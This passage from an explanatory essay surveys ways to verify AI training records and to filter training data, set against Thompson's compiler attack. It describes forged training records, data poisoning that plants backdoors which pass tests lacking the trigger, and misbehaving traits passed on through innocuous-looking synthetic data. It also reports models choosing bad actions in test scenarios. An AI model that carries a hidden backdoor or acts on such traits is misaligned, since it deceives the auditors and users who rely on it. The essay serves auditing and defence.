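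error = ‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ / ½(‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖)

This is the difference between the two results divided by how far the weights moved. Hardware noise keeps it above zero, so the verifier has to allow some tolerance.

Retraining every segment would cost as much as the original run. Choi and colleagues therefore added a cheaper test based on memorisation. For a passage d and weights W,

M(d, W) = average loss on text held out of training − loss on d

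A network is unusually good at predicting text it has just trained on, and this advantage then fades. M should therefore peak, on average, at the checkpoint right after the segment that contained d. An invented checkpoint doesn't show this pattern.

A dishonest developer might also look for starting weights or a data order that would make a false record pass verification. To prevent this, the protocol derives the random seed from a cryptographic hash of the whole dataset. Changing one character of the data then changes both the starting weights and the data order.

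The method was tested on a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights and on Pythia models with up to 1 billion. With 1% of the data, the new tests used 1.3% of the original training compute, not counting any retraining. The tests exposed records that spliced two runs together, records with interpolated checkpoints, and segments where the developer had skipped some of the declared data.

Undeclared data is much harder to detect, because the verifier can't test for memorisation of text they don't know about. When Choi and colleagues secretly added 5% computer code to one segment, the weights moved suspiciously far, and retraining confirmed the mismatch. But they acknowledge that small additions and backdoors can escape detection. This is a serious gap, since 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in the poisoning experiments described earlier. The protocol also doesn't cover reinforcement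 learning, where the data isn't known in advance.

The method builds on Proof-of-Learning, a 2021 scheme. *SciCheck* (2026) notes that researchers later forged records that passed the original scheme, using less computation than honest training requires. Choi and colleagues designed their tests to stop the attacks already published, but they do not prove that new attacks will fail.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) records every update instead of occasional checkpoints. A program running alongside the training takes a short fingerprint of the weights before and after each update, and another of the data. It signs these fingerprints and links them in a chain, so that altering an old entry breaks the record. It also replays randomly chosen updates. For a model with 2 billion weights, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory with this method.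 A verifier can then check whether a particular text was in the training data without the developer having to reveal the training method.

The weak point is that the signing program runs on the developer's own machines. Liu and Sharma disguise its workings and assume that the developer can't imitate or alter it. A purely cryptographic proof would avoid this assumption, but *OVIG* (2026) reports that such proofs still require too much computation for routine training of large models. Random replays are also less likely to catch false updates when there are only a few.

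### Where the comparison with compilers fails

Replaying OPEN-1B on different hardware is the closest counterpart to Wheeler's method. If a processor secretly altered the original run, the replay would not match it unless the auditor's processor made the same alteration. But everyone who replays the run uses Gensyn's software, so a hidden fault in that software would appear in every replay. Another team could write its own version from the published rules, which would give auditors something more like an independent compiler.

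That version would have to copy every rounding decision. Wheeler's independent compiler has much more freedom, because the source defines how the interim compiler must behave, however its instructions are arranged. A training recipe doesn't define the finished network's behaviour in this way. If the auditor changes the seed or uses different but equally correct training software, training produces a different network, and the recipe provides no basis for deciding which of the two is right.

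An auditor could still collect trustworthy data and train a separate reference model on it, which would be like having clean chips from another factory. The auditor would need several such models to learn how much untampered training runs vary, and would compare their features or answers because their weights would never match.

The data is also much harder to review than source code, because a reader can work out what a line of code does but can't tell from a document what a network will learn from it. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) explains that fine-tuning data that weakens a model's safety often looks harmless, which makes it hard to detect with filters that judge content. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) adds that examples that are acceptable in their original context can still cause a model to misbehave after fine-tuning.

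Developers often train a new model on synthetic data written by an older one, which creates a problem similar to Thompson's. According to *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), a model can pass on a trait through data that seems unrelated to it, and the trait can survive filtering for harmful actions. As with the infected compiler, a reviewer could read everything that went into the new model and find nothing wrong. Unlike in Thompson's attack, nobody has to plant the trait.

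Auditors may do better by measuring how an example affects the weights. *Follow the Gradient* compares examples by their gradients, the changes that training on each one would make to the weights, and processed 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight graphics processors. The gradients of insecure code aligned with those of the unrelated misbehaviour it causes, with a score of up to 0.865, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The method is promising, but the auditor needs examples of the misbehaviour to compare with.

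### Leaving a fault out of the data

A developer can also train a new model without the material that would teach it something unwanted. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. The computing contract for all the pretraining runs was worth $476,000.

Their filter looked for 6,178 technical terms. The strict version removed every document containing at least two of them, about 8% of the pretraining data. A milder version used a small language model to choose which of those documents to remove. Even when used throughout, it added less than 1% to the computation.

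The strictly filtered model scored 24.4% on one set of questions about the subject, which is about chance, compared with 36.3% for the unfiltered model. On a multiple-choice version, it scored 35.4% against 43.0%, so it kept some knowledge or ability to guess. Its average score on general tests fell by only half a percentage point. The filtered models also resisted relearning the subject through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. But they could still use the information when it was in the prompt.

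Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents from the training data, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. On medical text, the largest did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. When whole documents were filtered, the fraction was about 1/30. Both methods worked better as the models grew, which is encouraging for larger models.

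Tendencies are harder to filter out than knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues point out that removing toxic text hasn't reliably made models safer. They suggest that a model needs particular documents to learn precise facts, but can behave badly without any precise knowledge.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this with text about AI. They pretrained four models the same size as O'Brien's, using about 20,000 processor-hours for each, and had them choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios. The synthetic documents they added covered the scenarios drawn from articles, but not those drawn from textbooks.

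| Pretraining data | Bad choices, article scenarios | Bad choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped, but adding good examples helped far more. A model that ignored the content of the options would choose badly half the time, so the 45% may partly reflect this rather than a tendency towards misconduct. After further training, the model trained on extra stories of badly behaved AI made fewer bad choices than the unfiltered one, which is a reason not to judge a model by its training data.

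Filtering also can't guarantee how a model will behave after someone fine-tunes it. *No Safe Dose* (2026) found that image models could combine safe training images into unsafe pictures. Fine-tuning on only safe data raised the rate of unsafe pictures by about 9 percentage points in two models whose pretraining data contained no unsafe images.

### Untampered models that misbehave

A verified training record and a filtered dataset support different claims. The record helps to show that nobody interfered with the training. Filtering is an attempt to make the model behave as its developer wants. If W is the finished model,

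F(W) = faults from the declared training ∪ faults from undeclared changes

A complete, exact replay can show that the second set is empty, but it reproduces everything in the first set. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, training on ordinary web text about AI made a model choose bad actions more often, although nobody had planted the text for that purpose. Repeating that training exactly would produce a model with the same tendency, and the auditor would record a perfect match.

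Some deliberate attacks are also part of the declared training. If an attacker publishes poisoned web pages and the developer unknowingly collects them, they become part of the official dataset. The replayed model will then have the same backdoor as the developer's model, and the two will match. The record is still useful if someone later discovers the backdoor, because investigators will know exactly which documents to search.

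A backdoored model can pass every test that lacks its trigger, so good behaviour doesn't show that a model is untampered. An auditor who wants assurance that a model is both well behaved and untampered has to collect evidence for each.

A developer could combine the methods by filtering the data, training reproducibly and letting outsiders replay the run. For the knowledge that the filter targets, this could produce a reference fairly close to a golden chip. The auditor would have evidence that the material was missing from the data and that nobody had added it later, along with test results consistent with both. If a suspect model had the knowledge and the reference didn't, the auditor could treat the difference as real. For deception or flattery, which a model can learn from ordinary text, the same reference would deserve little more trust than any other base model.
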